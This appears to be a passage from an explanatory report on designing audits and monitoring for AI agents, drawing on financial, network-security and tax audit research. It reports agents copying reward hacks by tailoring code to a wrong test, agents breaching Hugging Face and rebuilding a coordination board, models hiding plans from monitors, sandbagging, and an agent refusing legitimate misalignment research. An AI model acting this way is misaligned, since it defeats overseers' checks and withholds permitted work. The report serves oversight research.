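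It is hard to say how well the rule works. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a review by the US Congress's audit office, found that FinCEN had no performance goals or measures specific to these reports. Financial institutions filed about 167 million of them in ten years, and law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% through FinCEN's portal. According to the IRS, the US tax agency, nearly 67% of its criminal investigations in fiscal 2025 had a main subject named in cash reports. Only 11.7% began with a filing under the Bank Secrecy Act, the law that requires both kinds of report. The filings seem to help investigators more with existing suspects than with finding new ones.

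GAO also found that some groups were too large to be useful. One bank described reports with more than 750 parties, and investigators said large reports can combine unrelated transactions, which makes the money hard to trace. Banks also had different thresholds for collecting the details they might need for grouping. One large bank recorded who was carrying out a transaction if it was for $500 or more, while three others did so only above $10,000. Recording more makes it easier to link transactions later, but it also means collecting personal information about many people whose transactions never lead to a report.

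Innocent people can also have reasons to stay below a threshold. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), by TIGTA, the tax agency's inspector general, examined investigations of split deposits. The money was legal in 91% of the 278 sampled cases where the inspector general could determine its source. In 54 cases the owners gave reasonable explanations for their smaller transactions, and in most of these the inspector general found no sign that anyone had looked into the explanations. Splitting a deposit to avoid a report is illegal even when the money is legal, so some of these people had broken the law. But the seizure programme was meant to disrupt criminal enterprises, and most of its targets were ordinary businesses such as restaurants and petrol stations.

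A fixed threshold also needs updating. Adjusted for inflation, the $10,000 threshold of 1972 would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and the adjustment would have removed at least 90% of the reports each year. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* reported that the threshold was still $10,000 in September 2026, though the Treasury was considering an increase. That same month, FinCEN renewed a much lower threshold of $1,000 for certain businesses near the Mexican border, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026). FinCEN also encouraged these businesses to report transactions that seemed split to stay below that threshold.

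### Many small probes from one source

Network security has a faster version of the same problem. Attackers often try many addresses on a network to find computers they can break into. One failed connection is weak evidence of an attack, because an honest visitor can also cause one by following an outdated link. Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, group connection attempts by source address and keep a running likelihood ratio for each source.

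They assume that an honest visitor's first attempt to reach a new address succeeds 80% of the time, and a scanner's 20%. A failure therefore multiplies the evidence that the source is a scanner by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a success multiplies it by 1/4. For a target of 99% detection and 1% false alarms, the program flags the source when the evidence reaches 0.99/0.01 = 99 and clears it at 0.01/0.99 ≈ 0.01. Four failures in a row are enough to flag a source, because they bring the evidence to 256, while three bring it only to 64.

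Jung and colleagues tested the method on a day of traffic at each of two research laboratories. They compared it with two existing programs. Bro flagged a source after it had tried 20 addresses, and Snort flagged one that contacted five within 60 seconds. At the larger laboratory, the results were:

| Method | Scanners caught | Flags that were correct | Average addresses tried before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
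| Running likelihood ratio | 96.0% | 96.3% | 4.1 |
| Bro | 15.0% | 100% | 21.4 |
| Snort | 12.6% | 61.5% | 14.1 |

Measuring the share of scanners caught favours the new method, because 692 of the 813 scanners were labelled scanners only because of their high share of failed connections, which is also what the method looks for. Jung and colleagues themselves call this argument nearly circular. The improvement in speed is more reliable. The new method caught all 121 scanners that Bro had identified, after they had tried an average of 4.0 addresses instead of 21.4.

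It falsely flagged 30 of 2,811 harmless sources, nearly all of them web crawlers or proxies. A proxy passes on traffic from many people, so grouping by its address mixes honest visitors with possible attackers. When one attacker uses many addresses, no single source makes enough attempts to be flagged. Jung and colleagues suggest combining the weak evidence from several sources but did not build such a system. Attackers can also fake the address of an innocent computer to get it blocked. Alsaleh and van Oorschot point out in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* that computers and services come and go on many networks, which would make failed attempts by honest visitors more common.

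Unlike Snort's 60-second window and the banks' business day, the running ratio has no time limit that a slow attack could outlast, which is an advantage for auditing AI agents. But it requires storing a record for every source, and it can produce too many alerts to handle. At the larger laboratory, it flagged nearly 14,000 sources in one day when worms were included, and the laboratory's blocking system could not cope with thousands of blocks a day.

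### Which alerts to read first

Hospitals have the same problem with alerts about patients' records. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, staff open records about 1.8 million times on a workday, which sets off more than 30,000 alerts. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) models the choice of which alerts to read as a game. The alerts come in types, such as an employee opening the record of a neighbour or of somebody with the same last name. The auditor ranks the types and caps the budget for each. The attackers know this policy, including the probability of each ranking if the auditor picks one at random, and each attacks at most one record.

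If an attack sets off an alert of a given type, the chance of catching it is the average share of that type's alerts that the auditor reads. Suppose ten alerts concern credentials and ten concern repositories, and the auditor can read ten in total. An undetected attack is worth 4 through credentials and 2 through repositories, and the agent loses 1 if caught. If the auditor reads the more dangerous credential alerts first, they use up the budget, and the agent gains 2 by going through a repository. With a cap of six on credential alerts, four audits remain for the repositories, and the agent expects

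credentials: 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 = 1.0

repositories: 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 = 0.8

The cap halves the agent's best result. In practice, the number of alerts changes from day to day, and on a busy day the last type in the order may get no audits. If the order is random, the agent can't know which type that will be.

Finding the best policy is computationally hard even when the order is fixed, so Yan and colleagues use an approximate search. In a small test case, the search came within 1% of the best result after trying about 2.5% of the possible caps. They then applied it to 28 workdays of Vanderbilt's records, which averaged about 420 alerts a day across seven types. With a budget of 90 audits, the model's attackers no longer gained anything from attacking. Auditing the most harmful types first did very badly because attackers could predict it. Random orders and random caps also did worse than the calculated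 policy. Yan and colleagues chose the payoffs themselves and don't know how sensitive the results are to that choice.

For distributed attacks, each alert could be a suspicious group of tasks, classified by what the tasks have in common. The game models an attack as happening all at once and setting off at most one alert, which can understate the auditor's chance of catching it. If an attack in the example had to set off both kinds of alert, and reading either was enough to expose it, the auditor would catch it 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 76% of the time with the same caps.

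### Following a finding to nearby agents

After an audit finds one bad run, the auditor has to decide whether to check the agents around it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how cheating spreads between agents. The agents worked on programming problems with one wrong test, which correct code always failed. They were instructed not to tailor code to the tests and to report a task they couldn't complete. Agents cheated by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

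In 12 networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code its six neighbours had written in the previous round. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

These figures support checking the neighbours, especially early on. In networks where the planted honest agents gave no warnings, cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. If the 44% applied throughout, auditing a cheater's six neighbours would find about 2.6 cheats. Six random audits would find about 0.7 in the first of these rounds and 1.8 in the last. Checking neighbours would therefore find about four times as many cheats as random auditing in the first round, and about one and a half times as many in the last.

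Which agents to check also depends on why several agents misbehave. If they copy each other, the auditor should trace what they read. Planting one accepted cheat in the team's shared record raised cheating from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in the networks, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so a neighbour's model matters as much as its position.

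In one experiment, rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. An audit should therefore cover every agent that opened the record after a cheat appeared in it, even if a reviewer had rejected that cheat.

The auditor should also check later work in the same conversation. When agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. These results come from one kind of programming task in which the cheating was visible. If an agent hid its cheating, other agents would have less to copy.

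Agents can also behave alike without contact because they share a disposition. In another of Vaid's experiments, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions, which said that code counted as accepted if it passed the visible tests. In such a case, the auditor should take a random sample of agents with the same model, instructions and kind of task, wherever they work. If 5% of these agents misbehave, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one that does.

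An auditor who doesn't know which explanation is right can compare agents that saw the bad run with similar agents that didn't. If agents cheat independently at the rates in Vaid's networks, five audits would find at least one cheat 94% of the time among exposed agents and 10% of the time among the others. Similar rates of cheating in both groups would suggest a shared disposition.

The auditor needs to search differently for deliberate coordination, because each agent may do a different part of the job. In the shared-folder example, checking whether other agents had also copied customer tables would reveal nothing about the permissions or the contractor. Random audits are weak here too, as they were for steps the auditor has to see together. Reading a random 10% of runs would turn up two or more parts of a five-part attack only 8% of the time. The auditor should instead collect every task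 that touched the same folder, credential or recipient, including tasks by agents that never exchanged a message, and have one person read them together.

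## What to do after an audit finds something

An audit that finds harm is only useful if somebody acts on the finding. A year after publishing the study of arms-control violations mentioned earlier, Iklé wrote an article asking what should follow detection. He warned that a violator may find ways to avoid or absorb the reaction, as Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*.

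OpenAI had several warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face. In late May 2026, an internal team noticed that agents in testing were reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI says that after the agents caused an outage on 4 July, its security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service. CyberScoop reported that evaluations resumed on 7 July. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) write in *Deviant Machines* that the rebuild had erased a message board the agents used to coordinate, but they had a new one the next day and began the attack on 10 July.

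The June alert came 13 days before the attack, so earlier detection alone would probably not have prevented it. OpenAI now requires staff to pause any activity they cannot clear within 30 minutes, which means an alert that nobody understands pauses the run.

### Responses that work on any agent

Some responses limit the damage even if no threat could deter the agent. The operator can undo a harmful step, end the run and cancel the agent's credentials. The operator can also search the agent's past work and withdraw the agent from use, which can prevent much more harm than repairing the one run that the auditor happened to read.

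Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 runs contain the same kind of harm. The auditor reads 50 runs at random and always recognises the harm. There is about a 40% chance of finding at least one bad run, but on average the auditor finds only 0.5 of the ten. Now suppose that any finding leads to a search of all the other runs for the same pattern, and that this search finds 80% of the remaining bad runs. The average number found rises to

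0.5 + 0.8 × (0.40 × 10 − 0.5) = 3.3

Reviews of agents' past activity can be slow and can miss incidents. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that OpenAI expected to need months to review its agents' logs, and that Anthropic's first search for cases where its models had reached real systems missed one of four.

Withdrawing the agent limits future harm. If the auditor catches each harmful act with probability 5% and withdraws the agent after the first catch, the agent commits an average of 1/0.05 − 1 = 19 harmful acts undetected. At 10% detection, the average is nine. These figures don't depend on the agent's goals, but they assume that the operator withdraws every copy of the model and that audits happen immediately. If audits run a week late, any harm done during that week adds to the total. Withdrawal also doesn't protect against a single catastrophic act.

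A repair can destroy evidence or leave the cause in place, as the rebuilt message board shows. The auditor should copy the records before the repair and check afterwards whether the behaviour has reappeared elsewhere. The auditor should also test any replacement model, because when Anthropic recreated its incidents, newer models still acted harmfully in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Claude Mythos 5.

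### When the threat of an audit deters

An agent that responds to penalties will behave well if

detection probability × gap ≥ gain from harm

where the gap is the difference between the agent's reward for behaving well and what it gets when caught. The condition comes from *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, by Agarwal, Lin and colleagues. If the gap is 20 times the gain, a detection probability of 5% is enough.

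An auditor has a 5% chance of catching a three-step attack if they catch each step with probability 1 − 0.95^(1/3) ≈ 1.7%. This assumes that the auditor catches the steps independently and that catching any one of them exposes the attack. If one reader sees either all three steps or none, the auditor has to open 5% of the trajectories to have the same chance.

The condition also assumes that the agent keeps its gain even when caught. If the operator can take the gain away, the detection probability only has to reach 1/21, or 4.8%. Roberts quotes the cheater's view of a response that only restores the original situation as "heads you lose, tails we're even". With that response, the gap is zero and the agent has a positive expected gain unless detection is certain.

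Wrong verdicts raise the number of audits needed for deterrence. If auditing 5% of runs would be enough with perfect verdicts, an auditor who condemns 80% of audited harmful runs and 5% of audited harmless ones has to audit 5%/0.75 = 6.7% of runs, because causing harm raises the chance that an audit condemns the run by only 75 percentage points. If audits condemn 30% of harmless runs, that difference falls to 50 points and the auditor has to audit 10% of runs.

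The operator can widen the gap by increasing the penalty, which is like the punishment rate in Blocki and colleagues' game, or by increasing the reward for good behaviour. OpenAI now rewards agents for stopping safely when they can't complete a task by permitted means.

### Why a heavier penalty can lead to fewer audits

In the mixed equilibrium of the solver-auditor game that Agarwal and colleagues study,

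share of good answers = (value of a catch − cost of an audit)/(value of a catch + cost of a false alarm)

audit probability = gain from a bad answer/gap

Suppose the auditor scores 1 for a catch, loses 0.1 for each audit and loses another 0.2 for a false alarm, meaning an audit of a good answer. The solver then gives good answers 0.9/1.2 = 75% of the time. If the gap is 20 times the gain, the auditor checks 5% of answers. Doubling the gap halves that to 2.5% but leaves the share of good answers at 75%. If the operator instead makes each catch worth 4 to the auditor, the share rises to 3.9/4.2 = 93%.

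An auditor committed to a fixed policy can't skip audits this way. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, by Das, Yu and Zhang, shows that if penalties double, such an auditor can halve its audit probabilities and get the same behaviour from agents at lower cost.

Agarwal and colleagues tested their approach on programming problems, using a version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, as both solver and auditor. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor then wrote a test meant to expose a fault, or declined to object. Both models learned from rewards. After each of 80 rounds, a controller chose among eight sets of rewards to find the one that best served the researchers' own goals. The researchers counted a wrong program that the auditor missed as the worst outcome.

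The hallucination rate, the share of all attempts in which the solver submitted a wrong program, fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. The controller's result was 52% lower than that of the best comparison method, which ended at 59.8%. On a separate set of 400 problems, the rate was 56.8%, compared with 84.0% for training with a fixed right-or-wrong reward.

Part of the improvement came from declining to answer. On the separate set, the solver declined so often that it solved fewer problems overall than the model with the fixed reward. Still, it mostly declined problems it would have failed. When the researchers forced it to answer every problem in the main test, it failed on 86% of those it would have declined, compared with 58% of all problems. They trained each method only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

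In one comparison run with a fixed set of default rewards, auditing collapsed because the solver improved until the auditor had little to gain from objecting. By round 46, the auditor declined to object 99.7% of the time, and the remaining errors went through. Agarwal and colleagues suggest sending a random share of the answers the auditor passed to a more reliable judge, and penalising the auditor for any errors the judge finds. Organisations could check human auditors in the same way.

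Training made wrong programs less frequent, but these were mistakes, so the experiment does not show that penalties would deter a model that was planning harm. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely. To be deterred, a model would have to expect detection, regard the penalty as a loss and hold back for that reason. The researchers could also run every program against known tests. A model that behaved well throughout training and caused harm only in real use would never have received the penalty.

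Lemieux and Abouzeid found nothing in the AI incidents of 2026 that matched classical deterrence, in which an offender holds back because it expects a sanction. They also point to experiments in which models penalised for openly planning to misbehave learned to hide their plans and kept misbehaving. Operators should therefore avoid training a model on the signals they use to detect harm.

### When many agents cheat at once

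Das and colleagues model people who may lie to obtain benefits, such as applicants to a US welfare programme that limits their assets to $2,000. The auditor announces an audit probability for each type of claim. They assume that audits always expose a lie and that the penalty is at least as large as the payment for the false claim. They also assume there are so many applicants that no single one affects the overall pattern of claims.

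Their policy leaves the lowest-paying claims unaudited. It audits higher-paying claims just often enough to keep the expected value of a lie at or below a chosen level:

audit probability = (payment − chosen level)/penalty

Applicants tell the truth if honesty would get them more than this level, and lie if it would get them less. If audits are expensive, it may be best to allow some lies.

In one example, half the applicants are entitled to 1 and half to 2, and the penalty for falsely claiming 2 is 4. If p is the audit rate, applicants entitled to 1 get the same payoff from lying as from honesty when 2 − 4p = 1, or p = 25%. At exactly 25%, they might all lie, and the auditor's payoff would be 0.25. Slightly above 25%, they all tell the truth, and the auditor's payoff is almost 1.88. The auditor should therefore audit slightly more often than the break-even rate.

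A limited budget makes this harder. Suppose there are 1,000 such applicants and 200 audits. If everyone is honest, there are 500 high claims, so the auditor can check 40% of them, and lying earns less than honesty. If everyone claims 2, the auditor can check only 20%, and a lie is worth 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 1.2, more than the honest payment of 1. Either pattern can persist. Das and colleagues prove that with 250 audits or fewer, no audit policy can rule out the pattern in which everyone claims 2.

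Copies of the same model are likely to make the same choice, so an audit budget that is enough while most of them behave may fail when they all misbehave at once. Unlike the welfare office, an operator of AI agents can withdraw the model as soon as audits start finding many violations. The other assumptions also fit AI agents imperfectly. Real audits miss harm, and a penalty in the game model brings the auditor income, whereas retraining an AI model costs money.

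### Auditing according to past results

Das and colleagues find that seeing the claims before setting the audit probabilities doesn't help an auditor that can check as many claims as it is willing to pay for, provided that penalties don't rise proportionally faster than payments. Their model covers a single round of claims. Over many rounds, an auditor can also use each agent's record.

Greenberg's tax model, in *Avoiding tax avoidance* (1984), uses audit results to sort taxpayers into three groups. The tax office audits a small group fairly often, a large group rarely and a third group always. A taxpayer caught cheating in the small group moves to the large one, and a taxpayer caught in the large group moves to the third. A taxpayer in the large group who is audited and found honest moves to the small group. People cheat in the small group but are honest in the large one, because being caught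 there would mean being audited for ever, so the third group stays empty.

Suppose cheating earns 1 in a period without an audit and nothing in a period with one. Each period, the office audits people in the small group with probability 50% and people in the large group with probability 2%. People leave the small group 25 times as fast as the large one, so only 1 in 26 (3.8%) are in the small group at any time. The office audits 3.8% of all people per period. If it spread these audits evenly and ignored people's records, everyone would cheat.

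The scheme works only if people care enough about the distant future. With these numbers, people in the large group do better by being honest only if they expect to stay in the scheme for at least about 2,500 periods, which is almost seven years if a period is a day. Raising the audit probability in the large group to 10% shortens this to about 100 periods, but then 17% of people are in the small group and cheat.

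Record-based auditing may also explain the Harrington paradox. In 1988, the economist Winston Harrington pointed out that US firms mostly complied with environmental rules even though inspections were rare, regulators seldom punished violators, and the expected fines were low compared with the cost of complying. His explanation was that regulators inspect firms with bad records more often, so a violation costs a firm more than the immediate fine. Others have suggested that firms care about their image, or that regulators are lenient with firms that report their own violations. The evidence for the paradox is limited. A Norwegian study from 2001 found no serious violations, but these carried heavy penalties, so ordinary deterrence could explain the result.

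The threat of future audits is probably much weaker for AI agents. An agent's run may end before anyone audits it, and the closer monitoring that follows then applies to other copies of the model. Those copies may share its goals, but nobody should assume that one copy will avoid causing harm to protect the others. The threat weakens further if the model is likely to be replaced soon. If the chance of replacement is 90%, the model's expected loss from being withdrawn is only a tenth as large. A gap of 20 times the gain then shrinks to twice the gain, and the required detection probability rises from 5% to 50%.

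Audit records are still useful for deciding where to audit. If one model causes harm ten times as often as another, the same number of random audits will find about ten times as many harmful runs, even if the threat of audits doesn't change the model's behavior. The operator should keep one record for all copies of a model version with the same instructions and tools, since each new copy would otherwise start with no record. After retraining, the model may be more or less harmful than its old record suggests, so the operator should audit the new version closely until it has its own record. The threat of closer audits also makes more sense for the companies and teams that run the agents, because they will still be operating when those audits begin.

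The quality of the audit may also matter. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) found that face-to-face audits generally improve later compliance, while audits by post sometimes reduce it. One possible reason is that people learn from a superficial audit how much it misses. Training a model on the results of superficial audits could have a similar effect, because it would reward whatever the audits missed.

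### The cost of acting on a false alarm

An operator can't wait for proof before doing anything, but it also can't withdraw a model after every alarm. A response is worth its cost if

probability that the agent is harmful × further harm prevented > cost of the response

The table applies this to invented but plausible figures.

| Response | Cost | Further harm prevented if the agent is harmful | Worthwhile above a probability of |
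|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the run and have someone read it | $50 | $50,000 | 0.1% |
| End the run and undo its work | $500 | $50,000 | 1% |
| Search 1,000 past runs | $10,000 | $200,000 | 5% |
| Withdraw the model for a month | $1 million | $2 million | 50% |

Suppose 1 run in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of harmful runs and 10% of harmless ones. A flagged run has a 0.9% chance of being harmful, which justifies pausing the run but not ending it. In the earlier resampling example, the probability was 1.6%, 28% or 84%, depending on the rate of honest errors. At 1.6% the operator should end the run, at 28% it should also search past runs, and at 84% it should withdraw the model.

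Retraining after a false alarm can also teach the model to avoid something harmless or even useful. In a stress test at Anthropic described by Lemieux and Abouzeid, an agent declined to invent new ways of making models misaligned, and other agents that shared its notebook then declined too. Nobody noticed for three days, which was a failure of monitoring. But an operator that trained its models never to depart from instructions would also lose agents that stop when they find a flawed experiment.

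Retraining should require stronger evidence than a pause or a search. The operator should also keep a copy of the old model, since investigators may need to resample it to find out whether the alarm was false.

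## Measuring the numbers the audit plan depends on

The calculations so far assumed values for how often auditors recognise harm and how often harmless runs look suspicious. Before relying on the results, an organisation has to estimate five inputs for its own agents and auditors: the recognition rate per audit, the false alarm rate, the cost per audit, the number of steps the harm needs, and the correlation between suspicion scores.

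The time an audit takes is the easiest number to measure, because auditors can log it. The log should include time spent reading context and following up false alarms, or the plan will contain more audits than the auditors can do.

Auditors can estimate the correlation between scores from past runs they have good reason to think are harmless. If ten scores each have a variance of 1 and their sum has a variance of 28, the average pairwise correlation is (28 − 10)/90 = 0.2. With 200 runs and roughly normal scores, the 95% interval for this average is about 0.14 to 0.26.

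The number of steps is harder to estimate because few organisations have a record of past attacks to count from. An organisation without one can list the ways an agent could cause a particular harm and count the steps in the shortest. An agent may be able to put several actions into one command, so a chain listed as five steps may take only two.

### Planted test cases

To estimate the recognition rate, someone outside the audit team puts records with known harmful steps into the auditors' ordinary queue and counts how many the auditors catch. GovAI reports that Anthropic and OpenAI test their monitors in a similar way, using made-up transcripts of what a misaligned model might do. The auditors shouldn't know which cases are planted. The queue also needs harmless cases that look odd, because otherwise an auditor who flags everything would get a perfect score.

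Suppose the auditors catch 59 planted cases out of 59. With a true recognition rate of 95% or less, they would do this at most 0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8% of the time, so the result supports a rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence. Other targets need different numbers of cases:

| Recognition rate to support, with 95% confidence | Cases needed if auditors miss none | Cases needed if they miss one |
|---|---|---|
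| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The organisation has to set the number of cases beforehand. If it keeps adding cases after a miss until the result looks good enough, the stated confidence is too high.

Showing that a false alarm rate is low takes many more cases. To support a rate below 0.1%, auditors would have to review 2,995 harmless runs without flagging any.

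Planted cases also use up the audit budget. Reading 59 trajectories of 20 steps each takes 1,180 step-readings, more than the budget of 1,000 in the earlier example. At the 27 minutes per case that Zhang's experts needed, the 59 cases would take about 27 hours. A small organisation may have to collect its test results over several months, and its agents may have changed by then.

The result also applies only to cases like the planted ones. Suppose auditors recognise 95% of attacks that resemble the test cases and 30% of other attacks. If half of the real attacks are of the other kind, auditors will recognise 62.5% overall. GovAI recommends making the planted attacks similar to the real ones an organisation might face, but nobody can be sure what those would look like. It helps to test each kind of harm separately, because 59 catches in a test about stolen passwords are no evidence that auditors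 would notice a slow leak of customer data.

Test cases can also look artificial. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes this problem in tests of the models themselves, where a model may notice inconsistent tool responses or an obstacle that seems designed to provoke it. OpenAI found that models that often reason about what a test is meant to check respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect awareness of being tested to improve their behavior. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so such tests may be more useful for deciding which model to audit most than for estimating how many attacks to expect.

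Real records are probably the best starting material for testing auditors. OpenAI already has models continue from de-identified real conversations, with another model imitating the tools' responses. An organisation could build planted cases in the same way, though the imitated responses can reveal which cases are planted. It can check for this by asking auditors afterwards which cases they thought were planted.

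Two auditors can also estimate recognition without planted cases by reading the same set of runs independently. If the first finds eight harmful runs, the second finds six, and four are on both lists, then the first caught four of the second's six and the second caught four of the first's eight. That suggests recognition rates of 67% and 50%, and about 12 harmful runs in total. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. This method uses real harm, but it overestimates recognition if both auditors miss the same difficult cases, and it needs enough harmful runs for the lists to overlap.

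### How much an error in each input matters

Estimates are rarely exact, so it helps to check how much an error would change the plan. If auditors catch 48 of 60 planted cases, the 95% interval for the recognition rate is about 68% to 88%. Across that range, scattered audits with a budget that covers 5% of steps would catch between 16% and 20% of attacks with five harmful steps, which is probably precise enough for planning.

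The next table starts from the earlier example, with f = 0.05, k = 5 and d = 0.8, and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Attacks caught by scattered step audits | Attacks caught by whole-trajectory audits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 5.0% |
| Recognition rate is 0.5 instead of 0.8 | 11.9% | 4.8% |
| Each audit costs twice as much | 9.6% | 2.5% |
| The attack has two harmful steps instead of five | 7.8% | 4.8% |
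| Auditors have to recognise two of the five steps | 1.5% | 5.0% |

A lower recognition rate weakens scattered audits much more than audits of the whole trajectory. An auditor who reads the whole trajectory has five chances to recognise the attack, so at d = 0.5 the chance of missing it every time is only about 3% (0.5⁵). An auditor who reads scattered steps usually has one chance at most.

However, the small drop from 5.0% to 4.8% assumes that the five chances are independent. If an auditor instead either understands an attack and recognises every step, or doesn't understand it and recognises none, whole-trajectory audits catch fd of attacks, which is 4.0% at d = 0.8 and 2.5% at d = 0.5. The figures for scattered audits hardly change, at 18.1% and 11.3%. To find out which assumption is closer to the truth, the organisation has to plant complete attacks as well as single steps. If auditors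 recognise half of the single steps but miss far more than 3% of complete five-step attacks, their misses are not independent.

The last row of the table has the largest effect, and planting more cases of the same type wouldn't reveal it. Someone has to decide what counts as proof of each kind of harm. If that is unclear, whole-trajectory audits are safer because they catch about 5% either way, while scattered audits catch either 18.5% or 1.5%.

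### How people perform as auditors

The best evidence on human accuracy comes from the controlled tests described earlier, in which people located risky steps much better than models did but were sometimes unsure which step had made a run fail. These people were working on research tasks, and many of the records contained harm or failure. An auditor who has cleared 200 harmless runs in a row may read the next one less carefully.

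Cybersecurity provides weaker evidence about fatigue. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) write in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that security analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of people in security operations centres experience burnout. Burnout is a good reason to worry about missed alerts, but the figure doesn't measure how many alerts people miss.

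An organisation can measure this directly by planting similar cases at different times in a shift and at different points in long records. But it would need about 140 cases early in the shift and another 140 late to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recognition from 80% to 65%. Few audit teams could do this in a month. Until they have the results, they can limit how long anyone reads without a break.

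The number of false alarms largely determines how much people have to read. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested simple AI monitors on agent runs. Some agents exploited flaws in how their work was scored, and others deliberately underperformed. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the best monitors caught about 80% to 90% of the bad runs. METR concluded that such monitors can be useful if people have time to review some false alarms. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, the auditor would have to read about 51 flagged runs for every 1,000. At 27 minutes each, that would take 23 hours, and the harmful run would be among them 80% to 90% of the time. These monitors date from October 2025. Newer ones may do better, but the agents they watch have also become more capable.

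Auditors may also depart from the audit probabilities in the plan. In the laboratory inspection games mentioned earlier, inspectors checked less often when penalties were heavier. An organisation's auditors may likewise check less often when they think the agent would lose a lot if caught.

The organisation can compare the audits its auditors carry out with the plan. In the schedule with three audits in ten periods, auditors should audit the first period 26% of the time. Over 100 such schedules, that is 26 first-period audits on average, and auditors who follow the plan have less than a 1% chance of doing 15 or fewer. Having a random number generator choose the audits, and recording every one that people skip, is safer still.

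### The cost of logs and monitors

Audits also need records, which can be expensive to keep. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and credit histories. They argue that keeping every model call, reasoning step and tool call would cost too much, and that different companies hold different parts of the data. They recommend detailed monitoring for high-stakes work and less for tasks such as summarising meeting notes. Partnership on AI, a non-profit where Srikumar leads the AI safety programme, warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents.

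Monitoring doesn't have to take much computation. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, Anthropic reduced the extra computation for a safety system that checks model outputs for policy violations from 23% to about 1%. It did this by running a light check on every output and a full analysis only on those the light check flags. For example, if the light check adds 0.5% and sends 2% of traffic to the full analysis, the total is 0.5% + 0.02 × 23% ≈ 1%. However, an attack that the light check misses never reaches the full analysis, so planted cases have to go through both stages.

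Network engineers save money another way, by recording perhaps one data packet in 1,000. This works well for measuring overall traffic but badly for multi-step attacks. Even if an organisation kept one agent step in ten at random, its log would contain every step of a five-step attack in only one of 100,000 such attacks. For the same storage cost, it is usually better to keep complete logs of the tasks that could do serious harm, or at least every tool call in them. Reasoning text is easier to give up, although it can help explain why the agent acted.

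### What companies know about their own monitoring

Most of what outsiders know about detecting harmful agents in practice comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. GovAI knows of no other companies that have published information about monitoring agents' finished work. Even these two don't publish enough for others to judge how well the whole process works. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag planted attacks, but later filters can discard some of those attacks, and it doesn't report how many reach a human reviewer.

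The losses at each stage multiply. Suppose the monitor covers 80% of agents' activity and flags 90% of the attacks in it, a later filter keeps 80% of those, and human reviewers act on 75% of what they see. The chance of catching an attack is then

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 43%

A company that published only the 90% figure would make its monitoring look more than twice as effective as it was. GovAI therefore recommends reporting how much activity the monitor covers, how many planted attacks reach human review, how many of those attacks the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes.

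Coverage needs its own measurement, because a search can miss incidents in transcripts it never examines. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search for cases where Anthropic's models had reached real systems. An AI agent carried out the first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which a model might have reached the internet. It missed one of the four incidents, which was in a set of transcripts of tests that also had internet access but that the agent had left out. Anthropic noticed the gap only while collecting transcripts for METR. Planting test cases among the 141,000 transcripts would not have revealed it, because the omitted set was not among them.

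Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. At ten minutes each, people would have needed about 850 working years to read them. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. Finding all four known incidents is a useful test, but it shows with 95% confidence only that the search recognizes at least 47% of such incidents (0.05^(1/4)). Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the search, and all of them happened in tests built by the same partner, so the search might do worse on other kinds of incident.

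When harm is rare, finding none is also weak evidence that there is none. If auditors read 1,000 random trajectories, recognise 80% of harmful ones and find none, up to 0.37% of all trajectories could still be harmful at 95% confidence, or about 37,000 in ten million. OpenAI notes that rare failures may take a long time to observe, and that safeguards that block an action also hide what the model would have done next.

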